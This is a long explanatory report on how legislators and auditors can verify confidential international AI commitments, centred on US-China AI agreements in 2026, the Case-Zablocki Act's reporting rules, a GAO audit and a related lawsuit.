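# How legislators and auditors can check confidential international agreements on AI

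## Confidential AI commitments and what there is to check

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at the time, which a small number of companies train in very large data centres. Since 2023, governments have made commitments to one another to discuss the risks of these systems, to warn each other of serious incidents, and to keep people in charge of certain military decisions. The public learned of some of these commitments from two or three sentences in a press release, and of one from a television interview with a finance minister.

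A confidential agreement is a commitment between governments that withhold all or part of its text from the public. It may be legally or only politically binding. Such agreements are awkward for overseers, meaning the legislators, committees, audit offices and appointed inspectors who examine what the executive has done. Overseers may have to approve funding for a commitment, or vouch for it to the public, without being free to publish its text. How far they can do this depends on the form of the commitment and on what they are trying to find out.

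### Who commits, and in what form

In international law, a treaty is a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In American usage, the word covers only agreements to which two thirds of the senators present have consented. An executive agreement is equally binding on the United States under international law, but the president concludes it without that vote, relying on a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own powers.

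Non-binding instruments rank below these. They are written understandings that create political but not legal obligations, and most memoranda of understanding are of this kind. A government that breaks one risks reproach and retaliation but not a legal claim. United States law still requires the State Department to report some non-binding instruments to Congress. Any of these forms can have a side agreement, which is an annex, letter or understanding that changes or completes the main agreement but is kept separate from it. The main text may then be public and bland while the important terms are in the side agreement.

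An oral understanding leaves the fewest records, but it can still be legally binding. In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Norway was bound by an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation in 1919. The judges could rely on the minister's note of what he had said. The modern equivalent is the interpreter's notebook or the official memorandum of the conversation, and an overseer should ask for these when no agreed text exists.

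Governments do not always announce which form they have chosen. After a summit, they usually publish a fact sheet or a readout, which is one government's summary of the meeting and not an agreement. The foreign ministry also does not always handle the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pursued the American-Chinese channel for AI incidents in meetings before the September 2026 summit, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A legislator who asks only the State Department for the papers on such a commitment may be asking the wrong department.

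### What the United States and China have made public

The public record can vary greatly from one commitment to the next, even between the same two governments, as it does for the United States and China. Their first official dialogue on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the two governments had scheduled a second round, but it did not go ahead as planned after Donald Trump returned to the White House. An overseer who had noted only that a dialogue existed would have missed that it had stopped. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must remain under human control. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published by the Czech news site Centrum.cz, cited that agreement as a precedent two years later.

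The two governments revived the dialogue in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* appeared, Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed the agreement in interviews, but the White House had not formally announced anything, so American legislators could still learn of the commitment officially only from Beijing.

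Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 produced the most specific public wording so far. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, and the Chinese State Council published its account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two passages together. The Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general.

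| Point | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages match almost clause for clause, which suggests that officials agreed on the wording together and each side then put in its own terms. The change of term may be harmless. It would matter if someone later had to decide whether the channel covers an accident with, say, a modest image-recognition system, because many readers outside Washington would take "super intelligence" to mean something far more powerful. Neither passage defines its term. As Berkowitz noted, it is also unclear what kind of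 incident would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would have to tell the other.

Differences of this sort are common in summit diplomacy because each government writes for its own audience, so they are weak evidence of a hidden text. For example, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the White House fact sheet on the May summit named rare earths, while the main Chinese readout left them out.

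The September commitments also fall short of what some American legislators have called for. The two governments announced a forum for talks and a hotline. Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues called on Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

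### The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two presidents had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, quotes him giving more than one version of the commitment. In one, humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes". In another, "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

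Armed forces use AI to pick out objects in drone footage, sort intelligence and assess threats, so a rule covering any decision would affect much of their daily staff work, while a rule covering only the launch of major operations would affect almost none of it. Even the narrower rule is unclear. Centrum.cz asked whether a commander could approve an operation as a whole or would have to confirm each strike. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington, warned that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

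The Chinese account is even vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), published on the day of the meeting, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. Shortly afterwards, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the United States had not yet published its own account, and VOA later reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the understanding.

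On 20 November, Trump also told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails" on AI. *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (KJZZ, 2026), a report by the American public broadcaster NPR, found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The remark describes an intention to agree on something later. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that, more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military understanding would work. At the end of November, Centrum.cz still found no published rules or published method of checking them.

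The public evidence is too thin to establish whether a secret text exists. Both sides may be withholding a signed paper. Each capital may instead have only a memorandum of the conversation, perhaps with different emphases, or Bessent may have been giving his own interpretation of the general sentence about human control in the Chinese readout. The evidence fits a shared position voiced in conversation at least as well as it fits a withheld document. If the understanding was oral, a legislator who demands "the agreement" will receive the truthful answer that there is none, and will learn nothing about what the presidents told each other.

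### What the parties may want to withhold

Where a text does exist, the case for withholding parts of it is strongest for technical details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent said on 10 November he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. General practices can be public, but the test questions need to stay secret because a developer could train a model to pass them without making it any safer, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain some of that knowledge. The results are sensitive too, because they may reveal a reliable way around a model's safeguards, which people could use to misuse the model until the developer fixes the weakness.

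The location of compute, meaning the computing hardware and processing used to train and run AI models, is also sensitive. A list of data centre addresses could help a saboteur or a trade rival. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. If Beijing declared every foreign site its companies use, it would show Washington which sites to target with the next restriction.

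Governments may also want to hide what they conceded in return for a commitment. Suppose that Washington eased a chip restriction in return for a Chinese commitment on testing. This example is hypothetical, and Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told The Straits Times that Democrats were signalling that they would press the administration for strict export controls once the new Congress met in January. An administration under that pressure might prefer to keep the concession in a side letter. This kind of secret deserves more suspicion than the other kinds because the government is hiding the concession from its overseers, among others.

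### Five things an overseer may want to establish

Knowing that an agreement "has been checked" means little without knowing what it was checked for. There are five separate things to check.

The existence of a commitment, meaning whether the parties made it at all, can be in doubt even after an official announcement. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, the White House reported in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese Foreign Ministry answered only that it "respects the US side's wording", which Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* took as neither confirming nor denying the claim. One party's announcement is good evidence of what that party believes, or wants others to believe, but confirmation by the second party is much stronger evidence that the commitment exists.

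Completeness means that the overseer sees every agreement, annex and side agreement. The Reuters report on Shenzhen describes an understanding that requires human involvement "and other safeguards". Because the other safeguards are unnamed, an overseer who checked only human involvement could not tell how much of the understanding remained unchecked.

Authenticity means that the text the overseer sees is the one the parties agreed to, including every amendment. Content is what that text obliges each party to do. Even with the authentic text, an overseer may be unable to establish its content, because a clause may refer to a technical protocol kept elsewhere or use a word that the two sides understand differently.

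Compliance is whether the parties do what the agreement requires. The September accounts contain one promise with a date, the exchange due by or in November 2026. The Korea Times expected it to take place at the Shenzhen summit. The leaders did discuss AI there, but Xinhua's account of their meeting mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Whether the two governments kept their promise therefore depends on whether the agreement counts a conversation between presidents as an exchange under the dialogue, so its content has to be established before compliance can be judged.

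An invented agreement helps distinguish the five. State A and State B agree to test every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ elementary arithmetic operations before its release, and to declare every large AI data centre on their territory. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach the threshold, so the testing rule applies only to very large training runs. The main text is public. A confidential annex contains the test methods and a list of 40 sites.

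An overseer in State A counts the 40 sites in the annex. Some weeks later, a satellite image shows a forty-first large data centre, in State B. There are at least five explanations.

The ministers may have signed the main text but not the annex, which was only a proposal. The annex the overseer read is then a real document that commits nobody, so existence fails for the annex but holds for the main agreement. Or the annex may be in force, but the executive did not produce a separate letter that lists military sites. Completeness then fails, even though every page the overseer read was genuine and both states are keeping their word. The overseer's copy may instead be a late draft that lacks the forty-first site, which was added on the morning of the signing. Authenticity then fails, even though no document is missing from the folder.

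The text may also be complete and genuine, but the overseer may have misread it. If the annex defines "large" by electrical power and the new site falls just below the threshold, State B does not have to declare it, and the overseer has misunderstood the content. State B has done something wrong only in the remaining case, where the site is above the threshold and State B left it off the list. Compliance has then failed even though the overseer has the complete, genuine text and has read it correctly. The missing data centre does not make the agreement incomplete in the sense above, because completeness concerns documents.

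Conversely, State B might test every model and declare every site for years while an undisclosed letter allows it to stop on a month's notice. An inspector who visited all its data centres would correctly report full compliance, but the legislature of State A would be wrong about what its government had obtained.

The satellite image cannot show which of these explanations is correct. A signature page would settle the first, and a search of the ministry's files might turn up the missing letter. To detect an outdated draft, the overseer must compare it with State B's copy, which State A's executive may be unable to provide without State B's consent. Checking the definition of "large" takes careful reading, probably with an engineer's help. To establish that the site should have been on the list, someone has to measure how much power it draws.

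## Which agreements a legislature must be shown

Legislators and auditors can examine only the agreements they are given. In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act sets out which international agreements the executive must give Congress, and when. Lawyers call this a duty to report. It differs from a duty to publish, which requires the government to make the text public, and from a consent requirement, which bars the government from committing the country until the legislature approves. Under a duty to report alone, a government can give legislators the full agreement while keeping it from the public, and the agreement stands even if every legislator who reads it objects.

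American law also has "report-and-wait" requirements, which fall between reporting and consent. The executive must submit a proposed agreement to Congress and wait a set period before it takes effect. Congress can pass a law against the agreement during that time, but if it does nothing, the agreement goes ahead. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), Congress has only occasionally passed disclosure rules for particular agreements or subjects. The Case-Zablocki Act covers agreements on any subject but has no waiting period. When Congress last amended the Act, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described it as "only the starting point" and no replacement for consulting Congress.

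### From signature to publication

Congress passed the Act in 1972 after a subcommittee discovered agreements on military aid and bases that the executive had made without telling legislators, according to *International Commitments* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The original Act gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement entered into force to send Congress the text. Because an agreement could enter into force long after it was signed, legislators could wait months or years to see it.

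The original Act also left out non-binding instruments, which presidents had come to rely on. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, quotes the legal scholars Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway as observing that most of the consequential agreements of the last three administrations were non-binding. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was probably one of them. Congress extended the Act to some of these instruments in December 2022, and the new rules took effect in September 2023.

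The amended Act, codified in the U.S. Code as *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*, sets a timetable for reporting agreements to Congress. Suppose the Commerce Department signs a legally binding agreement on testing AI models with a foreign government on 10 March, and the agreement enters into force on 1 September. The Commerce Department must consult the Secretary of State before signing and send the State Department the text by 25 March. The State Department must include the agreement in its next monthly report to Congress, which is due by the end of April on GAO's reading of the deadline.

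The agreement entered into force in September, so the State Department must report it to Congress again by the end of October, but it need not resend the text unless the wording has changed. It must publish the text on its website within 120 days of entry into force, by 30 December. Congress should therefore have the text eight months before the public does. Under the 1972 rule, the department could have waited until 31 October to show the text to anyone in Congress.

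The monthly report goes to the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker and minority leader of the House of Representatives, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The president's opponents therefore receive it whichever party controls Congress. The committees on intelligence, the armed services and commerce do not receive it, although an AI agreement could easily fall within their work. Their members have to get the text from colleagues or through some other law.

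With each text, the department must cite the legal authority for the agreement and state whether the government will need new laws or regulations to carry it out. This gives legislators early warning when the government has promised something that requires them to pass a law.

### Classified texts and side agreements

The monthly report must be unclassified, but it may have a classified annex. The State Department's regulations in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), require its treaty lawyers to put any classified text in the annex. Classifying an agreement therefore restricts which legislators and staff may read it, and under what conditions, but the department must still send it.

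The Act exempts agreements from publication if they contain classified information or anything another law protects from disclosure. The regulations extend this protection to information covered by any of the nine exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information, so an agreement that described an AI developer's unreleased model could stay unpublished even if it was not classified.

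Read literally, the exemption covers a whole agreement even if only a small part of it is secret. In the invented agreement between State A and State B, only the annex was confidential. If State A were the United States, the annex would count as part of the agreement's text, and the State Department could argue that it need not publish any of the agreement. The Act would still allow the department to publish the main text alone.

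The Act also exempts agreements on military operations, exercises and logistics, the terms of certain foreign aid, and texts that a treaty depositary or similar body has already published. A further exemption covers annexes that mainly set out technical details for a specific project under a published agreement. This exemption may matter a good deal for AI, because the most sensitive terms are likely to be technical. However, if such an annex contains nothing classified or otherwise protected, the department must supply a copy on request.

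Congress took more care over side agreements. Under the Act, the "text" includes any annex, side letter or similar document, whatever its title, that the parties conclude "contemporaneously and in conjunction with" the main agreement. The Act requires reading those words liberally, and the parties need not have signed everything on the same day. A secret letter signed a week after the main agreement would probably count, while one signed two years later probably would not. But if the later letter modified a binding agreement, the regulations would treat it as a new agreement that the department must report separately.

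Later technical documents are less likely to require disclosure to the legislature. The regulations give the example of an agreement to sell 1,000 tractors, followed by a document that arranges the sale of the first 100. The later document is not an international agreement in its own right, because the main agreement already identifies the terms closely. A protocol that updates the test questions under an AI agreement might be treated the same way.

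Congress can still obtain such a document if the chair or ranking member (the most senior minority-party member) of either foreign affairs committee requests it in writing. The State Department then has 30 days to supply it. The Act does not require the department to provide implementing papers from defence or intelligence agencies if Congress had no right to receive them before the 2022 amendment.

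### Which non-binding instruments qualify

The regulations treat a commitment as a binding international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding and, as a rule, word it precisely. They give a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as an example of wording that is too vague. A promise to involve humans in major military operations might also be too vague if nobody has defined "involve" or "major". The State Department's senior lawyers decide whether a document qualifies. Its title does not settle the question, so a memorandum of understanding can be binding.

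The State Department must report a non-binding instrument only if it meets two conditions. First, the United States must be negotiating, concluding or carrying out the instrument with a foreign government, an international organisation or another foreign body. That body can be private, so an understanding with a foreign AI developer could qualify. Second, either the instrument must be likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or the chair or ranking member of one of the two foreign affairs committees must have written to the Secretary of State about it.

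The regulations' factors for judging significance include the instrument's importance to relations with another country, its effect on the budget, whether it creates a new commitment or risk for the whole nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. An AI incident channel with China would rate highly on several of these. But the executive branch judges the significance of its own instruments. A department outside the State Department decides whether its instrument is significant enough to send in, and GAO notes that the department needs no specific authorisation from the State Department before concluding one. If Treasury officials judged an AI understanding to be minor, the diplomats who compile the monthly report might never hear of it.

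In most cases the regulations also exclude documents that record the general outcome of a meeting between senior officials, as long as the government publishes them within 30 days. This exception is of little use to a government that wants to keep the document secret, but it means the monthly report may omit some published summit statements.

The State Department does disclose some non-binding instruments. Its *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026) lists the 12 that it reported on 30 January 2026 as having become operative. One is a joint fact sheet from ministerial talks with Australia, five concern health, and five concern sending migrants to countries other than their own. The list gives little beyond titles, partners and dates, so legislators have to read the texts to learn what the United States promised.

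The rules on copies are also looser for non-binding instruments. When a department concludes a binding agreement, it must send the State Department the signed originals or certified copies, in every language the parties signed in. Before signature, a language officer must certify that the English and foreign texts have the same meaning. For a non-binding instrument, the department does not have to send the signed original, and the regulations contain no similar language check.

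That check would have been useful for the September 2026 incident channel, which Washington and Beijing described in different terms. But even for binding agreements, the regulations do not require the State Department to send Congress the language certificate, so an overseer who doubts a translation has to ask for the certificate.

### What a letter can do

Legislators can use the letter to bring an instrument under the Act without first persuading the executive that it is significant. In the best-known example, which did not involve AI, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, the ranking member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio in April 2025. She requested the text of arrangements with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed. The State Department then included the diplomatic notes between the two governments in its May report,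 according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026).

Shaheen was in the minority, but she could send the letter without a committee vote or the Republican chair's support. It is hard to know how much difference the letter made, because the notes might have qualified anyway as significant for foreign policy. But after the letter, the department could no longer leave them out by calling them minor. A letter also means the instrument must be published, subject to the usual exemptions.

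Only four people in Congress can send such a letter at any one time. They also have to know that there is something to request, and in the El Salvador case Rubio had announced the arrangements himself. The Act does not specify how precisely a letter must identify an instrument. A ranking member who suspected an unannounced understanding could try describing it by partner, subject and date, for example as any understanding with China on military AI since May 2026. The State Department might object that this description is too general, but it would then have to explain its objection to a senior legislator.

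Congress will not obtain a draft agreement by sending the department a letter. The Act's definition includes instruments still under negotiation, but the regulations require the department to send only those that the parties have finalised. While two governments are still discussing what Trump called "joint guardrails", Congress would have to rely on briefings.

### The exclusion for defence and intelligence

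The Act does not cover a non-binding instrument that the government signs or carries out under the legal authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or an intelligence agency. Under the regulations, a letter from a chair or ranking member does not change this. The exclusion applies only to non-binding instruments, so the State Department must still report a legally binding agreement between two intelligence agencies, in the classified annex if necessary.

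Nobody outside the executive can say exactly how much the exclusion hides. Nixon reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, who called the exclusion "a major gap". Many of these may be routine papers on training or supplies that would fail the significance test anyway. But even if only one in a hundred were significant, Congress would lose its right to see about 60 of them.

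The exclusion depends on legal authority, not subject. For example, the State Department reported a multilateral "Political Understanding on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy" as a qualifying non-binding instrument, one of the few AI instruments known to have been reported under the Act. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department relied on the president's constitutional authority to represent the nation in foreign affairs, as it has for every instrument of this type whose legal basis it has published.

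The name resembles that of an older American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By November 2023, 32 states had endorsed those non-binding guidelines, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Similar names do not show that the two are the same instrument, so anyone checking the monthly reports would need to compare the texts.

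The executive reported the Political Understanding, which is encouraging for overseers but weak evidence of what it will do next time. The exclusion also covers instruments that the government carries out under defence authorities, whoever signs them. Since the armed forces would have to carry out most rules on military AI, the executive could have argued that the Political Understanding was exempt. A later administration, or the same one with a more sensitive text, could make that argument.

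An arrangement for testing AI models is a harder case. Suppose that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency within the U.S. Defense Department, agrees with a foreign counterpart to test how well frontier models can break into computer networks and to share the results. Whether Congress has a right to the text under the Act depends on the form of the arrangement and on who makes it.

| The testing arrangement | Must the State Department report it? | Could a letter bring it in? |
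|---|---|---|
| Legally binding, made by the National Security Agency | Yes, in the classified annex if the text is classified | No letter needed |
| Non-binding, made under intelligence authorities | No | No |
| Non-binding, made by the Commerce Department under its own authority, and significant for foreign policy | Yes | No letter needed |
| Non-binding, made by the Commerce Department under its own authority, and routine | No | Yes |

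The tests and the foreign partner could be identical in all four cases. An administration that wanted to keep the arrangement out of the monthly report could make it non-binding and give the work to an intelligence agency. It might also do this for good reasons, since intelligence agencies know a lot about breaking into networks and often prefer informal cooperation, so an overseer could not infer the motive from the form of the agreement.

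Congress might also learn of the testing arrangement through a briefing, because separate laws require the intelligence agencies to keep the two congressional intelligence committees informed of their activities. But a briefing may not include the text of the underlying understanding, and the foreign affairs committees may not attend. If the Commerce Department signs the arrangement and the National Security Agency runs the tests, each set of committees could reasonably assume that the other has the text.

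### Understandings that nobody wrote down

The Act requires the government to put the substance of oral international agreements into writing so that it can report them, but has no such requirement for oral non-binding understandings. The Congressional Research Service thinks the definition of a qualifying non-binding instrument could arguably include these understandings. However, it also cites Supreme Court decisions that suggest the opposite. Under their reasoning, if Congress required a written version of one kind of commitment and did not mention the other, it may have meant to leave the other out. The State Department's regulations do not appear to settle the question.

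The gap matters for the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the November 2026 meeting in Shenzhen. If that understanding was oral and non-binding, the executive can plausibly claim it has nothing to report. The executive might also describe the two presidents' remarks as separate statements of policy. Under the regulations, a commitment that one government makes on its own is not an international agreement, though officials are supposed to check whether it is part of a larger exchange of promises.

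The regulations do give legislators one way to obtain a written record of an oral arrangement. Whenever a question arises over whether such an arrangement is an international agreement, officials must write it down, and the State Department's lawyers must then decide. A legislator could therefore formally ask the department whether the Shenzhen understanding is legally binding. The department would probably say no, but officials would first have to put the understanding in writing, and a chair or ranking member could then request the document by letter.

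This approach might not work. The regulations do not specify who may raise the question, and they do not require the department to send Congress the written version of an arrangement that turns out to be non-binding. The department could also argue that one government's note of a conversation is not an instrument. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the writing requirement to oral non-binding understandings, an option the Congressional Research Service lists.

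### After Congress has the text

Under the State Department's regulations, an agreement remains legally valid even if the regulations' rules were not followed. An unreported agreement can therefore still bind the United States, and the foreign partner can still rely on it.

The courts may help somewhat with publication. The publisher of Lawfare, an online magazine on national security law, has sued the State Department for publishing some texts late and failing to publish others. On 31 August 2026, a federal district court rejected most of the department's arguments for dismissing the case. The judge reasoned that a publisher suffers an injury when it cannot get information the Act requires the government to disclose, and may ask a court to order publication. The court has not yet decided whether the department broke the law.

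The ruling would be less help to someone seeking a confidential AI agreement. If the text is classified, the Act does not require the department to publish it, so an outsider cannot claim to have been denied information the law promised to the public. Congress has a separate right to the text, but the judge did not base the ruling on it.

Legislators who have read an agreement and dislike it can refuse to fund it or pass a law against it, which the president may veto. In 1988 and 1989, and again from 2005 to 2007, Congress enforced the Act by barring the government from spending federal funds to carry out agreements that the State Department had submitted late. Nixon points out that the bar ended as soon as the text arrived, which limited the incentive to submit it on time. She would make the restriction automatic for every late agreement and require a vote of Congress to lift it.

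Such a rule would work better for some AI commitments than for others. A joint testing programme needs staff and computing time, so a cut in funds would stop it. A promise to keep a human involved in military decisions may cost almost nothing. To block it, Congress would have to legislate on how the armed forces make decisions, and it might have to do so without revealing in open debate what the president had agreed to.

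## How an overseer can know that nothing is missing

A legislator can read every text in the State Department's monthly report without learning whether the report has left anything out. Careful reading sometimes turns up a clue, such as a reference to an "Annex C" that is not in the report, but officials who want to hide a side letter are unlikely to mention it in the main text.

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check a company's debts. They can check that the recorded debts are real by picking entries in the accounts and looking for the invoices behind them. To find out whether any debts are missing, they have to start with something outside the accounts, such as suppliers' statements, and check that each debt appears in the accounts. An overseer of international agreements likewise needs evidence that does not come from whoever compiled the list of agreements. It might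 come from budget payments, ministers' diaries, the foreign partner's announcements or the officials who negotiated the agreements.

### The audit of June 2026

When Congress widened the Case-Zablocki Act in 2022, it told GAO to review the State Department's reporting every three years for nine years. The first review, published in June 2026, covers what the department sent to Congress between October 2023 and March 2025. The auditors built a database of the 311 unclassified agreements and qualifying non-binding instruments that the department had reported under the new rules, and compared the dates with the legal deadlines. In *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice*, Hollis (2026) notes that 88 of the 311 were non-binding.

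The department missed one or both of its deadlines for reporting 90 of the 311 agreements to Congress, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Officials concluded one agreement on 4 November 2024 and should have reported it by the end of December, but Congress did not hear about it until the end of March, almost five months after its conclusion. Until then, a legislator could not have told that agreement apart from one the executive was deliberately withholding.

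The auditors drew a representative sample of 156 items and checked whether each was on the department's website as of 15 July 2025. About a quarter did not have to be there, for example because they had not yet entered into force or were exempt. Of the rest, the department had published an estimated 86 per cent, but only 53 per cent within the 120 days that the law allows. The margin of error is about five or six percentage points.

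| | Binding agreements | Non-binding instruments | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported late to Congress | 30% | 25% | 29% |
| Published (estimate) | 77% | 100% | 86% |
| Published on time (estimate) | 38% | 78% | 53% |

Hollis, who once worked in the department's treaty office, reads these figures as a sign of better practice with non-binding instruments. They may also reflect selection, because each agency judges for itself whether its non-binding instrument is significant enough to report. The department could publish every instrument it received while agencies left many others unreported.

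Much of the delay had ordinary causes. Officials at all six of the other agencies that GAO interviewed admitted sometimes missing the 15-day deadline for sending a new agreement to the State Department, and blamed staff turnover, slow post from the foreign partner and discussions about whether an instrument qualified. The State Department could not easily tell which agencies were late, because its database does not record which agency concluded an agreement or when the text arrived. Its treaty staff had to search their files by hand to trace the 90 late items to 19 agencies. The department plans an online portal for submissions, but it will cover only binding agreements and will not track lateness.

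### What an unanswered request means

GAO's most important finding on completeness is that the State Department lacks "reasonable assurance" that it identifies everything it should report. Auditors use the phrase to mean high but not absolute confidence. Each month the department asks its own bureaus and more than 100 federal agencies, in writing, for their non-binding instruments. Recipients need to reply only if they have something to submit. When an agency does not reply, the department's treaty lawyers cannot tell whether it made no such instruments, forgot about one, thought one too minor or chose not to report one.

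The request also leaves out which legal authority agencies relied on, although the department's own regulations require them to state it. The Act's exclusion for defence and intelligence instruments depends on legal authority, so if agencies never state theirs, the treaty lawyers are unlikely to notice that two agencies interpret the exclusion differently.

Staff who know of an omission have nowhere obvious to report it. The 2022 law gave the department 270 days to set up a way for its personnel to report suspected violations. By May 2026, more than two and a half years after that deadline, it had not done so. Officials pointed to the email inbox that receives agencies' submissions, but the monthly instructions do not mention using it to report a violation.

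GAO explains in its methods appendix that it used the 311 items as the department had received them from agencies and did not search independently for others. It could therefore check whether reported agreements had reached the website, but not whether agencies had reported every agreement. The audit is strong evidence of weak controls, but it does not prove that agreements are missing or indicate how many might be.

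GAO also excluded classified agreements and instruments from its audit. State Department officials told the auditors that they deliver these to Congress on paper. GAO did not report how many there are or how promptly they arrive, so its late rate cannot be applied to a classified AI agreement. Fewer people handle classified texts, which could speed up or slow down their delivery to Congress.

The officials added that no agency had reported an oral agreement during the period, and that American agencies do not make oral international agreements. That answer does not cover the Shenzhen understanding, which may have been non-binding. The officials also said that nobody in Congress had used the right to request an implementing agreement, which is one of the few tools legislators have for finding papers outside the monthly report.

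Older research gives more direct evidence of omissions. *Why We're Suing the State Department Over International Agreements* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the legal scholars Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway found "systematic and consistent underreporting to Congress" in the decades after 1972, with hundreds of agreements never reaching lawmakers.

### The State Department's reply

GAO made seven recommendations. It asked the department to track when agencies submit their texts, to assess that record periodically and to collect the legal authority for non-binding instruments. It also recommended that the department set up and publicise a channel for staff to report violations, and ask agencies to confirm periodically that they have submitted everything or have nothing to submit. The last two recommendations were for written publication procedures and a searchable website.

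The department accepted five of the seven recommendations. It said it already had publication procedures, which GAO disputed, and it called the periodic confirmation unreasonable. According to Hollis, it objected that nobody had asked for anything similar with the 500 or so other reports it owes. The department also disliked the word "attest" in the draft, because attesting has legal significance. GAO changed the word to "confirm" and suggested that once a year might be enough. GAO's summary page lists all seven as open.

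The department thus rejected the recommendation that would do most to show that nothing is missing. Following it would take only modest work. If 100 agencies answered every month, the department would have to file 1,200 replies a year, but annual confirmations would reduce that to about 100. Hollis thinks the department's decades of late and missing reports justify the extra work, particularly because officials build careers by negotiating agreements and get little credit for reporting them.

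### What a lawsuit can find

The Lawfare lawsuit, filed in March 2026, concerns the publication of agreements, which seems to have worsened after the period the auditors studied. Anderson writes that the department abruptly stopped posting agreements in July 2025, while it was cutting staff, and resumed only sporadically. He has an interest in the case as general counsel of the organisation that brought it, but archived copies of the website support parts of his account.

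CREW, the watchdog group representing Lawfare in court, lists missing agreements on deporting people to Costa Rica and Panama, defence sales to Saudi Arabia and Qatar, water deliveries from the Rio Grande, and commercial space launches in Sweden. An administration would gain little by hiding an agreement on water deliveries, so disorganisation probably explains at least some of the gaps.

The ruling of 31 August 2026 allowed the claims about agreements named in the complaint to proceed. The judge dismissed a broader claim that the State Department had decided to stop complying with the Act, because the complaint contained too few facts to make this plausible. The department also argued that other agencies might never have handed over the texts, according to the opinion reproduced in Law.co's *Lawfare Institute v. United States Department of State* (2026). The judge called this speculation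 and held that the duty to publish belonged to the State Department in any case.

The argument should worry Congress more than it worried the court, because if it is right, the department that compiles the list for legislators may not know what belongs on it. The lawsuit cannot fix this. A court can order the release only of agreements already known to exist, and Lawfare could name only those that officials had discussed or journalists had reported. Anderson has asked readers to send in any agreements they know of but cannot find on the website, which is a crude version of the auditor's search from outside the accounts.

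### Three cases of missing pieces

Starting in 1969, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Senator Stuart Symington searched far more thoroughly, sending its own staff overseas to investigate American security commitments. According to GAO, the undisclosed agreements the subcommittee found led Congress to pass the Case-Zablocki Act.

The subcommittee could start from something visible, such as a base or a shipment of weapons, and ask what the two governments had promised each other. Some AI commitments would leave similar traces, such as foreign engineers working at a national testing laboratory or an unexplained licence to export chips. A promise not to do something, or to keep a human involved in a decision, might leave no visible trace.

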